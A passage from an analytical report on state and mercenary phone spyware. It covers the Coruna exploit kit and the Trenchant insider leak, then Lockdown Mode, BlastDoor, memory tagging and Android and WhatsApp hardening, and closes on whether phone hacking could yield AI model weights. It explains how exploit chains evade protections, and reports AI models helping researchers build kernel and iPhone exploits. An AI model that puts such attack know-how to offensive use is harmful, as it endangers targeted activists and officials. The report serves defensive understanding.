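A government could apply that pressure without a treaty by buying only from companies that follow the guidelines. A company that supplied an abusive customer would then lose sales, which is a more direct cost than a six-year lawsuit. But monitoring customers is only useful if the company can act on what it finds. Civil society groups asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a company disable a customer's system remotely, but didn't get them, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Paragon, which says it can neither see misuse nor disable a customer's system, could promise to vet its buyers without changing its product.

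Critics want binding law. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls for an enforceable framework, and Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre told Starks that states should attach binding conditions to their purchases and guarantee that victims are notified. Voluntary rules were probably the most that this group of countries would accept, and fewer than half of those present endorsed even those. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, also told Starks that countries are taking steps at home, but there is no clear way to track what any of them has done.

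## Why the campaigns that come to light mostly belong to spyware customers

When a zero-click attack on a specific person becomes public, the attacker is usually a government that licensed spyware from a company such as NSO or Paragon. Very few known cases point to a top-tier agency running its own exploit chain, although the best-funded agencies can spend far more on hacking than NSO does.

The pattern is weaker for other kinds of phone attack. Russian state groups have repeatedly attacked phones through hacked websites, sometimes with DarkSword. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes another such campaign, linked to APT29, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Criminals now also attack iPhones in large numbers. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones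 without a single tap* (2026) covers a security report in which criminal attacks accounted for most detections.

Spyware customers may dominate the known targeted cases because agencies attack few phones, leaving little to find. Agencies could also be attacking many phones and rarely getting caught, in which case they must have exploit chains that no outsider has seen.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Would agencies have many unseen chains? |
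|---|---|---|
| Customers attack more people | Spyware dominates even if every attack is equally easy to discover | Not necessarily |
| Agencies have other ways to get the information | Agencies save exploits for people they can't reach otherwise | Not necessarily, though they may keep some in reserve |
| Many customers share one company's tools | Discoveries come in clusters | Yes, if agencies are about as active |
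| Customers' targets ask researchers for help | Agency attacks on activists come to light, while those on soldiers don't | Yes |
| Investigators study abuse against civil society | Agency attacks turn up when somebody examines other people's phones | Yes |
| Agencies are more careful | Their campaigns last for years and come to light by luck | Yes |
| Western firms avoid exposing allied services | Makers fix flaws without saying who used them | Few, since a fixed flaw is no longer secret |

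### Fewer targets and other kinds of access

NSO said in 2021 that it had 60 customers in 40 countries, whereas only a few governments can build their own chain of exploits for the iPhone. NSO's customers also attack many people, and in 2019 they used a single exploit against about 1,400 WhatsApp users. These larger numbers of attackers and targets could explain much of why the campaigns that come to light mostly belong to spyware customers, even if those customers hide their attacks as skillfully as other governments do.

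But some state campaigns reach just as many people. In August 2019 Google's Project Zero described hacked websites that attacked every vulnerable iPhone used to visit them. The attackers used five exploit chains with 14 flaws. Project Zero estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors a week and that the effort had lasted at least two years. Apple replied that the attacks had lasted about two months and affected fewer than a dozen sites, all with content related to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. Neither company named the attacker, but news reports identified it as the Chinese state.

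China has also used an exploit it apparently didn't have to develop. In November 2018 a Chinese researcher won a prize at a hacking contest for an iPhone exploit chain. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that, according to US government findings, Chinese intelligence had used this chain against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaws it relied on in January 2019.

An agency may also have easier ways to get someone's communications than planting spyware on a phone. American law lets agencies compel US companies to hand over foreigners' messages. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into American phone companies and intercepted some politicians' calls and texts. Neither method reveals the contents of Signal chats, which are readable only on the phones at each end.

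High prices suggest that governments still badly want phone exploits. In September 2023, Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, offered up to $20 million for some phone exploits, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. An agency with good alternatives to phone hacking may attack few phones and still keep several exploit chains ready for people it can't reach any other way.

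### How one discovery exposes many customers

A spyware company's customers share exploits, code and often a server design, so discovering one customer's attack can expose others. The code Citizen Lab captured in the Emirates in 2016 helped Amnesty recognise Pegasus in Morocco and then in France. FORCEDENTRY, an exploit found on a Saudi activist's phone, helped Apple identify American diplomats who had also been targeted. An agency that builds its own tools can't be exposed through other customers in this way, because it has none.

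Suppose that 20 customers share one company's tools and each attacks ten people. Each target has a 0.5% chance of leading to discovery, and one discovery exposes all 20 customers. Investigators then have a 63% chance of exposing them all, so they expose about 13 on average. If 20 agencies with separate tools also attack ten people each and are no more careful than the customers, each agency has only a 5% chance of exposure, and investigators expose about one on average.

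The real gap is probably smaller, because a discovery rarely exposes every customer. NSO's customers, for example, used separate iCloud accounts, and their data passed through relays. But customers' use of the same spyware is still one of the best-supported explanations, since so many Pegasus cases began with traces from earlier ones.

### Whose phones investigators examine

The main public investigators serve activists and journalists. A foreign officer or a weapons engineer is unlikely to send them a phone, and they might decline the case if one did. For both reasons, attacks on the people an agency is most likely to target tend to stay hidden.

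If this explanation is right, investigators should find agency attacks when agencies target activists, and also when someone examines phones belonging to other kinds of people. Consistent with the first prediction, researchers who followed attacks on Uyghurs and Tibetans found several Chinese campaigns. Operation Triangulation came to light in the second way.

Triangulation is the main exception to the mercenary pattern. Kaspersky (2026) recounts that it noticed the campaign in its own corporate Wi-Fi traffic and that the attackers had targeted dozens of its employees. Each attack began with an iMessage that the phone's owner never saw. The attackers used four zero-days and checked each phone before installing the main implant, which existed only in memory and disappeared when the phone restarted. On the day Kaspersky published its findings, Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the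 US National Security Agency of infecting several thousand iPhones with Apple's help. Apple denied helping, and Kaspersky has never named a government. The sophistication of the attack and the four years without a known vendor still make a government agency a more likely culprit than an ordinary spyware customer.

A single case can't show how many similar campaigns exist. But security companies rarely disclose attacks on their own employees' phones, so it is striking that one of the few to do so found an attack this advanced.

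Apple's warnings may reflect a fairer sample of attacks, since Apple can look for attacks on any user, but they are weak evidence of who was responsible. They have reached ministry staff in Germany and companies in Berlin. Apple doesn't name the attackers, and in April 2024 it replaced "state-sponsored" with "mercenary spyware" in its public guidance. A person attacked by an agency could therefore receive a warning that suggests a spyware company was involved.

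### Care, and silence about allies

Triangulation's operators took care to screen their targets and delete the message that had let them in. Spyware companies take similar precautions, and Pegasus also screens its targets and deletes some of its traces. Triangulation's operators also took a large risk by attacking people who hunt malware for a living.

Other state campaigns were much less careful. The websites aimed at Uyghurs attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, and the Russian group that planted DarkSword on Ukrainian sites didn't fully understand its own code. Agencies seem to differ from one another at least as much as they differ from spyware companies. The most careful agencies are the hardest to judge, because outsiders can study only the campaigns that have been caught.

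Western security companies may also be slower to expose allied services. Triangulation is consistent with this, since a Russian company found it. But in March 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Google had ended a Western government's counterterrorism operation by exposing 11 zero-days that the government was using against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. Google published the flaws but did not say who had used them.

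So political reluctance probably affects whether attackers are named more than whether flaws are fixed. Agencies could have used some of the 48 zero-days from 2025 that Google couldn't attribute. Any agency that did would have avoided blame but still lost its exploits.

### Coruna

Coruna most complicates the division between agencies and spyware customers. It is an *exploit kit*, a package of exploits that identifies a visitor's phone and picks the ones that work on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March, reports 23 exploits that formed five complete chains. Together they covered iPhones running iOS 13, released in September 2019, through iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023.

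Google first captured part of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. Apple had fixed the Safari flaw that sample exploited more than a year earlier. That summer, the kit turned up on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that later used DarkSword, was behind these attacks and sent the exploits only to selected iPhones in one area.

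By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put Coruna on many fake finance and cryptocurrency websites. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, regardless of its location. The implant searched for bank details and the recovery phrases that give access to cryptocurrency wallets. Google learned the name Coruna from a test version of the kit that the group had left on one site with the developers' labels still readable.

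iVerify estimated that the criminals had infected at least 42,000 phones. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* repeats the researchers' description of this as a first, which is debatable after the attacks on Uyghurs. It is the first known case in which criminals used exploits of this quality on such a scale.

Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one user to the next, but it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. The trade has continued since. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 advertising domains to a campaign in over 47 countries that used kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) describes another method, in which attackers buy expired domains from which thousands of websites still load old analytics or advertising code. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026)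 reports that the leaked kits are reaching employees' iPhones.

### Who built it

Google did not say who made the kit, but it noted that the kit's extensive comments were in native English. It also found that two of the exploits used the same flaws as Triangulation. That overlap proved little about who made the kit, because the flaws had been public for years and anyone could have written new exploits for them.

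Kaspersky's *Coruna* provides stronger evidence. Some of the attack sites were still online, so Kaspersky could download the kit and compare its code with what it had captured in 2023. One of Coruna's five kernel exploits was an updated version of the Triangulation exploit. The other four used the same framework, and the developers had written two of them after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation.

The old exploit also checked for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023. Apple had fixed the flaws this exploit used by then, so the checks served no purpose in it. According to Kaspersky, the developers added the checks for their newer exploits and then rebuilt the old one from the same shared code. The checks would be hard to explain if somebody had merely assembled the kit from published research. Kaspersky concluded that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both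 campaigns.

None of this identifies the author's country. The English comments could have come from an American, British or Australian developer. iVerify, however, believes the kit has links to the US government because it resembles earlier tools that researchers associate with that government. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports an American origin as a possibility, and CyberScoop adds that the kit may come from a leaked government framework.

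If Kaspersky is right about the shared author, there are two main ways to explain the kit's first known user:

1. A private company built the framework for several governments. Triangulation's operator and the surveillance company's customer both got it through commercial channels, and Triangulation is less of an exception than it seems.
2. An agency or its contractor built the framework for a few allied services, and it later leaked to the surveillance company.

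The second explanation fits the American theory better, and a criminal case in Washington shows that such leaks happen.

### The Trenchant case

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the United States and its close allies. It was formed from two smaller firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth made the tool that the FBI used in 2016 to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and former Australian intelligence officers helped start Linchpin. Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, had also worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025).

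In April 2022 Williams contacted Operation Zero under a false name. Over three years he sold it eight of his employer's tools, which he had copied from a network not connected to the internet. According to Zetter Zero Day, the first sold for $240,000, with further payments due if the tool worked and if he later supplied updates. Another sold for $2 million. The contracts totaled more than $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million.

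The FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company put Williams in charge of its internal investigation, and it fired one of his subordinates. Williams made his last sale in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. They confronted him in August with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contractor's loss at $35 million. A court later ordered him to pay his former employer and its parent company $10 million, in addition to an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*.

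News reports have plausibly connected this theft to Coruna. Trenchant employed people who wrote iPhone exploits. Williams was selling to a Russian broker before a suspected Russian group used Coruna, and MeriTalk quotes the US Treasury as saying that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". A South Korean broker was also reselling some of the code, which could have reached a surveillance company that way. The eight stolen tools could contain Coruna's 23 exploits, because Trenchant sold some products as bundles of components.

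But prosecutors have never disclosed what the eight tools attacked. Colleagues told the subordinate whom Trenchant fired that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits, which he hadn't worked on. Google also hasn't named the surveillance company whose customer used Coruna first, so outsiders can't check whether that company dealt with Operation Zero. It is reasonable to suspect that Coruna came from Trenchant, and Williams may have leaked it, but the evidence proves neither.

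### What remains of the line between mercenary and agency tools

Williams's lawyer told the court that the stolen exploits were "commercial products" that Trenchant could sell to any customer without government permission. The Department of Justice said the company meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Both statements could be true if Trenchant chose its customers more narrowly than the law required. Trenchant would then differ from NSO mainly in its customers.

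That makes it harder to distinguish a spyware customer from a top-tier agency. An Australian agency that uses an exploit from Trenchant has bought a hacking tool from a private company, just as a Pegasus customer does. One useful test is whether the agency could carry on if the supplier stopped helping. By Paragon's account, a Graphite customer could carry on for only about 12 hours. A top-tier agency could repair the exploit or replace it with its own, even if buying one is cheaper.

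By this test, UNC6353 looks more like a customer than a top-tier agency when it uses Coruna or DarkSword, even though it probably works for a state. China's use of the prize-winning chain is harder to classify because the state didn't find the flaws itself but seems to have turned the chain into a working operation within weeks.

The distinction therefore still applies to operators, but not to tools. One kernel exploit apparently went from an espionage campaign against Kaspersky to a surveillance company's customer, then to a suspected Russian group and finally to people stealing cryptocurrency. Investigators who capture an exploit can sometimes tell who wrote it, but authorship is now weak evidence of who is using it. Some cases classified as mercenary spyware may involve tools that an agency paid for.

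### How far the record applies to a top-tier agency

The technical lessons apply best, because an agency attacks the same iPhones as NSO, through the same message parsers and browsers, and Apple's fixes break the agency's exploits too. Coruna gives some idea of how quickly a capable developer recovers. Kaspersky exposed Triangulation in June 2023, and by around the end of that year Triangulation's developers apparently had two new kernel exploits. NSO took about two months to replace its first WhatsApp exploit, although that was a different kind of repair.

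Coruna also shows how many of a developer's exploits can stay out of public counts. Google lists 11 of the 23 exploits without a number from the standard public catalogue of flaws, though Google may still match some of them to known flaws. One of the 11, a kernel exploit called Gruber, worked on every version from iOS 15.2 to iOS 17.2.1, a span of about two years. Outsiders don't know how long the developers had it or how often anyone used it.

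The record is a much poorer guide to how many people agencies attack, whom they choose and how long their exploit chains last. Most of the chains with known dates lasted between two weeks and nine months from first known use to fix. Triangulation ran for at least four years, perhaps with several sets of exploits. An agency that has few targets and doesn't share its exploits with other customers should usually keep a chain longer than a spyware company does, but one campaign isn't enough to estimate how much longer.

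It would also be wrong to assume that agencies don't get caught. Triangulation's operators lost their exploits because their targets monitored their own Wi-Fi.

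## Lockdown Mode and other ways of hardening a phone

A phone maker can't find every flaw, but it can make the remaining ones harder to exploit. Suppose a stranger sends a picture designed to overflow the memory reserved for its thumbnail. The phone could refuse to process the picture, process it in a sandbox that contains no valuable data, or halt the program as soon as the overflow begins. Apple uses all three approaches. Lockdown Mode, the only one the owner has to switch on, removes features. BlastDoor isolates the code that reads incoming messages, and Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived on iPhones in September 2025, makes memory flaws harder to exploit.

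### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Attackers had already broken into devices through most of the features that Lockdown Mode restricts. When Apple announced the mode, Fortune (2022) noted that hackers had used several of these features to bug devices. Lockdown Mode works on any iPhone running iOS 16 or later, and on iPads and Macs with equally recent software, according to EFF's *How to*.

| What the mode restricts | The attacks this makes harder |
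|---|---|
| Most message attachments, apart from some images, video and audio | Malicious files from strangers, such as the Wallet pass in BLASTPASS |
| Link previews in Messages | Attacks that make the phone fetch something from the attacker's server |
| Complex web technologies in Safari | Browser exploits that arrive through a link, an ad or network injection |
| FaceTime calls, unless the owner has called that person in the past 30 days | Exploits hidden in the data that sets up a call |
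| Invitations to Apple services, such as Home | Attacks like PWNYOURHOME, which began with HomeKit |
| Connections to a computer while the phone is locked | Copying data from a seized or stolen phone |
| Automatic connection to insecure Wi-Fi, and 2G | Network injection and fake phone masts near the target |
| New configuration profiles | Settings files that reroute the phone's traffic or let somebody else manage it |
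| Location data in shared photos | None directly, but the data can reveal where the owner lives or works |

Lockdown Mode's web restrictions matter most against attacks delivered through ads. To run JavaScript quickly, a browser translates it into the processor's own instructions while the page is open. The translator is complicated, so it often has flaws. It also needs permission to create new code that the phone will run, which attackers also want. In Lockdown Mode, Safari turns this translator off, so JavaScript runs more slowly.

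An owner can exempt a website or app from Lockdown Mode if it stops working properly. But exempting a news site also restores the full JavaScript engine for the ads on its pages.

Lockdown Mode mainly protects Apple's own apps and the web engine that other iPhone apps share with Safari. It doesn't control which messages and calls WhatsApp accepts from strangers. An exploit like the one NSO's customers delivered through WhatsApp calls in 2019 could therefore still reach WhatsApp, even though Lockdown Mode blocks unexpected FaceTime calls.

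### How BlastDoor isolates messages

Apple introduced BlastDoor in iOS 14 in 2020 without announcing it. Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero worked out what it did by taking the software apart, and described it in January 2021. Before BlastDoor, much of the work of reading an iMessage took place in processes with fairly wide access to the phone. Now an incoming message goes through these steps:

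1. One process receives the encrypted message and decrypts it.
2. It passes the contents to BlastDoor, which can reach almost no files and can't open a connection to the internet.
3. BlastDoor unpacks the message and works out its structure.
4. It hands a simpler version to the rest of the phone, which can then display the text or the preview.

Apple wrote most of BlastDoor in Swift, a programming language that automatically checks whether data fits in the memory reserved for it. BlastDoor relies on older image decoders, some of which lack that protection, so a flaw in one can still give an attacker control of BlastDoor's process. The attacker then has to escape from that process, which can do very little.

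iOS 14 also slowed down attackers who guess. Some earlier exploits crashed a process again and again, learning a little about the phone's memory layout each time it restarted. Apple made the phone wait longer after each crash, up to about 20 minutes. Groß estimated that such an exploit would now take between several hours and half a day, instead of a few minutes.

NSO avoided BlastDoor with FORCEDENTRY and later attacked it directly with PWNYOURHOME. Isolation still adds a link to the exploit chain, which makes the chain more expensive to build and gives Apple another place to break it. It has no noticeable downside for the phone's owner.

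### Memory tagging, step by step

Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is available on devices with Apple's A19 and M5 processors or later. Apple describes it as a combination of secure memory allocators, which decide where a program's data goes, and an improved form of memory tagging. The allocators keep different kinds of data apart, so data that overflows its assigned space is less likely to reach anything useful to an attacker. Tagging catches many of the overflows that still happen.

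The processor divides memory into chunks of 16 bytes and gives each chunk a tag, a number from 0 to 15. Suppose an app needs 32 bytes for a tiny thumbnail:

1. The phone reserves two chunks and gives both the tag 5. The next chunk, which belongs to another part of the program, has the tag 9.
2. The app gets the address of its two chunks. The address has spare digits at the front, and the phone stores a 5 there.
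3. The app writes the first 32 bytes of the picture. Each time, the processor compares the 5 in the address with the 5 on the chunk, and they match.
4. The malicious file contains 40 bytes. Byte 33 would land in the chunk tagged 9, but the address still contains a 5, so the processor stops the program.

Tagging also catches a program that uses memory it has already given back. When the app no longer needs the thumbnail, the phone changes the tag on those chunks, perhaps to 12. If an attacker then tricks the app into using the old address, which still contains a 5, the app crashes.

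There are only 16 tags, so many unrelated chunks share the same tag. An attacker who can choose where the spill lands, but doesn't know the tags, has about a 1 in 16 chance of hitting a chunk with a matching tag. An exploit that needs three such guesses succeeds about once in 4,096 attempts. A wrong guess crashes the program and may leave a log for investigators. Attackers therefore try to learn the tags first, and Apple built in extra protection to keep the tags secret.

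Tagging can miss small overflows. If an app reserves 28 bytes, it gets two full chunks, so four extra bytes would still fit in the second. Tagging also doesn't stop attacks that use logic bugs, such as NSO's search-filter trick or the iMessage flaw behind the Graphite infections, because the program uses its own memory correctly.

### An exploit that survived MIE

Apple says MIE disrupts every known public exploit chain, including Coruna and DarkSword, according to Random Chaos' *Researchers bypass Apple's MIE with first public M5 kernel exploit*. That is good news for anyone who might be targeted with a leaked kit, but the developers of those chains wrote them for devices without MIE, and an exploit designed for a protected device would be a harder test.

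In May 2026 the security research team Calif announced the first public kernel exploit to work despite MIE, on a Mac with an M5 processor. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) recounts that Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April and that the exploit took five days to develop. Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit.

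According to the post quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, the exploit started from an ordinary user account and ended with full control of the Mac. It was "data-only", meaning it changed values the kernel trusted rather than making the kernel run new code. The attacker must already be running a program on the Mac, so it isn't a zero-click attack. In a phone attack, an exploit like this would come near the end of the chain, after the attacker had entered through a message or web page and escaped the sandbox.

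Apple fixed the two flaws in macOS 26.6. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* still describes MIE as overlapping filters that block many classes of flaw. By then, Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March. iVerify says that iPhone bugs may resemble those in other systems but are much more complicated to exploit, partly because of hardware protections. MIE probably makes many flaws unusable to attackers, but a small team with a good AI model can still find some that it doesn't block.

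### Lockdown Mode against real attacks

The best evidence that Lockdown Mode stops real attacks comes from PWNYOURHOME, the Pegasus exploit that later turned up on Stelios Kouloglou's phone. Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) found that for a short time in 2022, targets whose phones were in Lockdown Mode received a warning when somebody tried the exploit. NSO may later have found a way to avoid setting off the warning, but Citizen Lab hadn't seen the exploit succeed on any phone in Lockdown Mode.

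The warnings hurt NSO more than a silent block would have. When an attack fails unnoticed, the operator loses only that attempt, but an activist who sees a warning may send the phone to Citizen Lab.

In 2023, Citizen Lab believed that Lockdown Mode blocked the BLASTPASS exploit, and Apple's security engineers confirmed this. The claim is credible because the exploit needed a type of attachment that the mode blocks. But the infected phone wasn't in Lockdown Mode, so the evidence comes from assessing the exploit rather than from seeing the mode stop that attack.

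Coruna checked whether a phone was in Lockdown Mode and stopped if it was. MacRumors (2026) took this as a sign that the mode was working. Lockdown Mode did protect the phone's owner, but that doesn't prove that the exploits would have failed. Coruna also stopped when the visitor was using private browsing, even though that leaves most of the browser's JavaScript engine unchanged. The developers may have wanted to avoid cautious people, who are more likely to notice an attack or have their phones examined. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reports a similar explanation, that spyware stops to avoid leaving traces.

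The evidence on DarkSword is more indirect. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends Lockdown Mode for people who can't update, but doesn't report testing it. The code suggests the advice is sound. In Malaysia, PARS Defense's customer used a loading page that checked for a list of browser features and sent visitors whose browsers lacked even one to a harmless site. The list included WebGL, a technology for drawing 3D graphics on web pages, which Lockdown Mode disabled when it launched. That check alone would probably have turned away a phone in Lockdown Mode, whether or not the customer intended it to. DarkSword's sandbox escape also relied on a flaw in the graphics library behind WebGL.

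A court case has shown that Lockdown Mode can help against someone who physically has the phone. In January 2026 the FBI raided the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, in a leak investigation. Its forensic team couldn't extract data from her iPhone because it was in Lockdown Mode, according to the court record quoted in Schneier on Security's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter*. The record covers only the FBI's efforts up to the time it was written, and it doesn't show whether the mode stops remote attacks.

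### The Calif demonstration

On 3 November 2026 Calif posted a video of a successful attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes how the user accepts a PDF through AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and an animation made by Calif soon takes over the screen. The user then installs iOS 27.2. The animation returns when they enter the passcode, so the exploit has survived the update and the restart.

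Stefan Esser, a member of the team, explained some of this to the German news site Heise. In Lockdown Mode, a PDF that arrives through AirDrop or Safari opens in Apple's Preview app. Preview has MIE only when Lockdown Mode is on, so the mode adds protection there as well as removing features, but the team bypassed that protection. The exploit survived the update because it used a flaw in a part of the phone that the update didn't change. Nobody outside the team knows whether the attack would also work on an iPhone that already had iOS 27.2.

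Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, calls the video the first confirmation that Lockdown Mode can be fooled. The attack was one-click, because the user had to accept a file sent over AirDrop. By default, an iPhone accepts AirDrop files only from contacts, and the setting to accept them from everyone turns off after ten minutes. A distant attacker couldn't have used AirDrop, but a PDF on a website might offer a similar route.

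Esser dismissed Apple's statements about Lockdown Mode as mostly marketing. He argued that the mode can't prevent anything and can only disable functions, tighten protections and turn zero-click exploits into one-click ones. He is right that it offers no guarantee, but requiring a click greatly helps a minister or activist who refuses unexpected files.

The demonstration also suggests that such attacks are getting easier to develop. According to a talk by the team, Calif can build one-click and zero-click attacks within a few hours using an unreleased OpenAI model for cybersecurity. Calif hasn't demonstrated a zero-click attack on a phone in Lockdown Mode.

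### From "no known infection" to "it works"

In March 2026 Apple told TechCrunch that it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode. Citizen Lab repeated the claim after Apple's August round of warnings. Calif's demonstration doesn't contradict this claim, because the team attacked its own phone. As of early December, nobody had publicly reported a spyware infection of a real target's phone in Lockdown Mode.

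Apple's statement covers only mercenary spyware attacks that it knows about, but headlines have turned it into a claim that nobody has ever hacked a phone in Lockdown Mode. Apple rarely knows who is behind an attack, so it is unclear how it would classify an infection by a top-tier agency.

How much a clean record proves depends on how many people use the mode, and Apple doesn't publish that number. Suppose investigators have confirmed 200 infections of phones that could have run Lockdown Mode. Suppose also that the mode is useless, and that attackers pay no attention to it. Some of the 200 phones should then have had it switched on:

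| Share of targets who use the mode | Expected infections with the mode on | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 2% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

If one target in 200 uses Lockdown Mode, its clean record is weak evidence, because even a useless setting would have a clean record more than a third of the time. If one in 20 uses it, the record is very hard to explain unless the mode protects people somehow. Use is probably well above average among activists who have had a warning and advice from Access Now, and they are also the people whose phones investigators examine. Among officials, it could be close to zero.

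Attackers who avoid Lockdown Mode weaken the inference in a different way. If every spyware company avoided phones in this mode, as Coruna's developers did, those phones would stay clean even if the exploits worked on them. An owner might not care why a phone stays clean, but the reason matters for anyone an attacker particularly wants, because an operator who passes over one cautious activist in a list of 50 might still take the risk for a head of government.

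Failures could also go undetected. If investigators recognise only a quarter of the infections that get past Lockdown Mode, the 2% row in the table becomes the 0.5% row. This is quite possible, because an exploit that beats the mode would be valuable, and its owner would probably use it rarely and with an implant designed to avoid detection.

Lockdown Mode very probably stops most of the zero-click attacks that spyware customers have used so far. The clean record would be weak evidence by itself, but the PWNYOURHOME warnings and the mode's design also support this conclusion. The evidence justifies less confidence that the mode would stop a top-tier agency willing to build an exploit for one person's phone.

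### Android and WhatsApp

Google's closest equivalent is Advanced Protection, which came with Android 16 in 2025. One switch turns on a group of settings:

- The phone installs apps only from approved stores.
- It disables 2G and doesn't reconnect by itself to insecure Wi-Fi.
- While locked, it refuses new data connections through its USB port.
- Chrome runs JavaScript without its optimising compiler, much as Safari does in Lockdown Mode.
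- Phones with suitable processors use memory tagging in more of their software.
- The phone restarts if it stays locked for three days.

Advanced Protection restricts attachments from strangers less than Lockdown Mode does, so attackers can reach more parsers. But Google has announced intrusion logging, a feature Lockdown Mode lacks, which stores encrypted copies of the phone's logs online, where an implant can't delete them. If it works as described, it would address one of the main reasons investigators confirm fewer infections on Android. Advanced Protection has no public record against real spyware comparable to Lockdown Mode's.

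WhatsApp added Strict Account Settings in January 2026. They block attachments from people who aren't in the user's contacts, disable link previews, silence unknown callers and restrict who can add the user to a group. The group restriction would have hindered the Graphite attacks, in which the attacker added the target to a group and sent a PDF. Silencing a call helps only if the phone also doesn't process the caller's data, since the 2019 exploit worked even if nobody answered. The settings also don't protect against an attacker who first takes over a contact's account.

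### Updates and restarts

Updates stop n-days, which is enough against leaked kits and against customers whose supplier has fallen behind. Apple has tried to get fixes onto phones sooner. Since iOS 26.1 it has been able to send small fixes for Safari and its web engine without a full update, according to ElcomSoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*. It has also begun notifying people whose iPhones run versions that the leaked kits can attack, heise online's *Apple* reports. For the fullest protection, Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* advises people to update before turning the mode on.

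Updates cannot fix some flaws. *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* (Mendes, 2026) describes one in the start-up code that Apple builds permanently into those chips, which are in iPhones sold from 2018, such as the XS and the 11. An attacker normally has to connect a cable to use this kind of flaw, so the danger is mainly to phones that are seized or stolen. The only fix is to buy a newer phone.

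Restarting a phone removes an implant that exists only in memory, as Pegasus apparently did on iPhones by 2021. The attacker can reinfect the phone with the same zero-click exploit, but each new attack is another chance to get caught. An operator who wants a month of continuous access to someone who restarts their phone every day needs about 30 infections instead of one. If each has a 1% chance of leading to discovery, the risk over the month rises from 1% to 26%.

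Calif's exploit survived a restart, so people should not rely on restarting for protection. Restarting also wipes any evidence in memory, so a person who has just received a warning from Apple should ask an investigator before restarting or updating the phone. TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* reports that Access Now also advises against erasing it.

### Costs, and what gets through anyway

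| Measure | Cost to the owner | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | Missing attachments and previews, slower or broken websites, missed FaceTime calls | Other companies' messaging apps, files the owner accepts, flaws in features that stay on |
| BlastDoor | None noticeable | Flaws in BlastDoor and in code outside it |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement | The price of a recent iPhone | Logic bugs, and memory flaws that tagging misses |
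| Android's Advanced Protection | Fewer sources of apps, slower websites | Most flaws in code that processes messages |
| WhatsApp's strict settings | Missed files and calls from new contacts | Attacks from a contact's account, and through other apps |
| Fast updates | A few minutes, and sometimes lost evidence | Zero-days |
| Daily restarts | A minute a day, and lost evidence | Reinfection, and implants that survive a restart |

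Lockdown Mode is more of a burden in some jobs than in others. A reporter who gets documents from strangers, or a diplomat whose counterparts call on FaceTime, loses phone functions they need for work. Websites can also detect the mode, since Coruna could do so from a web page, and their operators can infer that the visitor expects to be attacked.

Turning on Lockdown Mode after an infection may not help. In 2023 the security company Jamf showed that malware already on an iPhone could display a fake Lockdown Mode that looked right but changed nothing, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Malicious Lockdown Mode attack tricks users into thinking their iPhone is secure*. Jamf's method worked because whoever controls a phone also controls what its screen shows, not because of a flaw in Lockdown Mode.

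None of these measures protects a conversation once it reaches someone else's phone. They also don't stop a phishing message from persuading the owner to give away a Signal PIN, or an intruder from getting the same files from an employer's servers.

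## What an attacker gains from the phone of an AI lab employee

States can infect the phones that AI lab employees carry, but this alone does not give them a lab's model weights, which are stored elsewhere. People who worry about these phones often assume that it does.

### From an infected phone to stolen weights

The infections of ministers, diplomats and the Serbian student whose phone Citizen Lab examined are good evidence for the first premise. However, they show only that states can infect some phones, and an employee with an updated iPhone in Lockdown Mode would be a harder target.

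A model's weights are far too large for an ordinary phone. A trillion weights at one byte each would take up a terabyte, about 370 times as much data as the attackers copied from the Spanish prime minister's phone. A lab also has no reason to put the weights on a phone, which couldn't run a model of that size.

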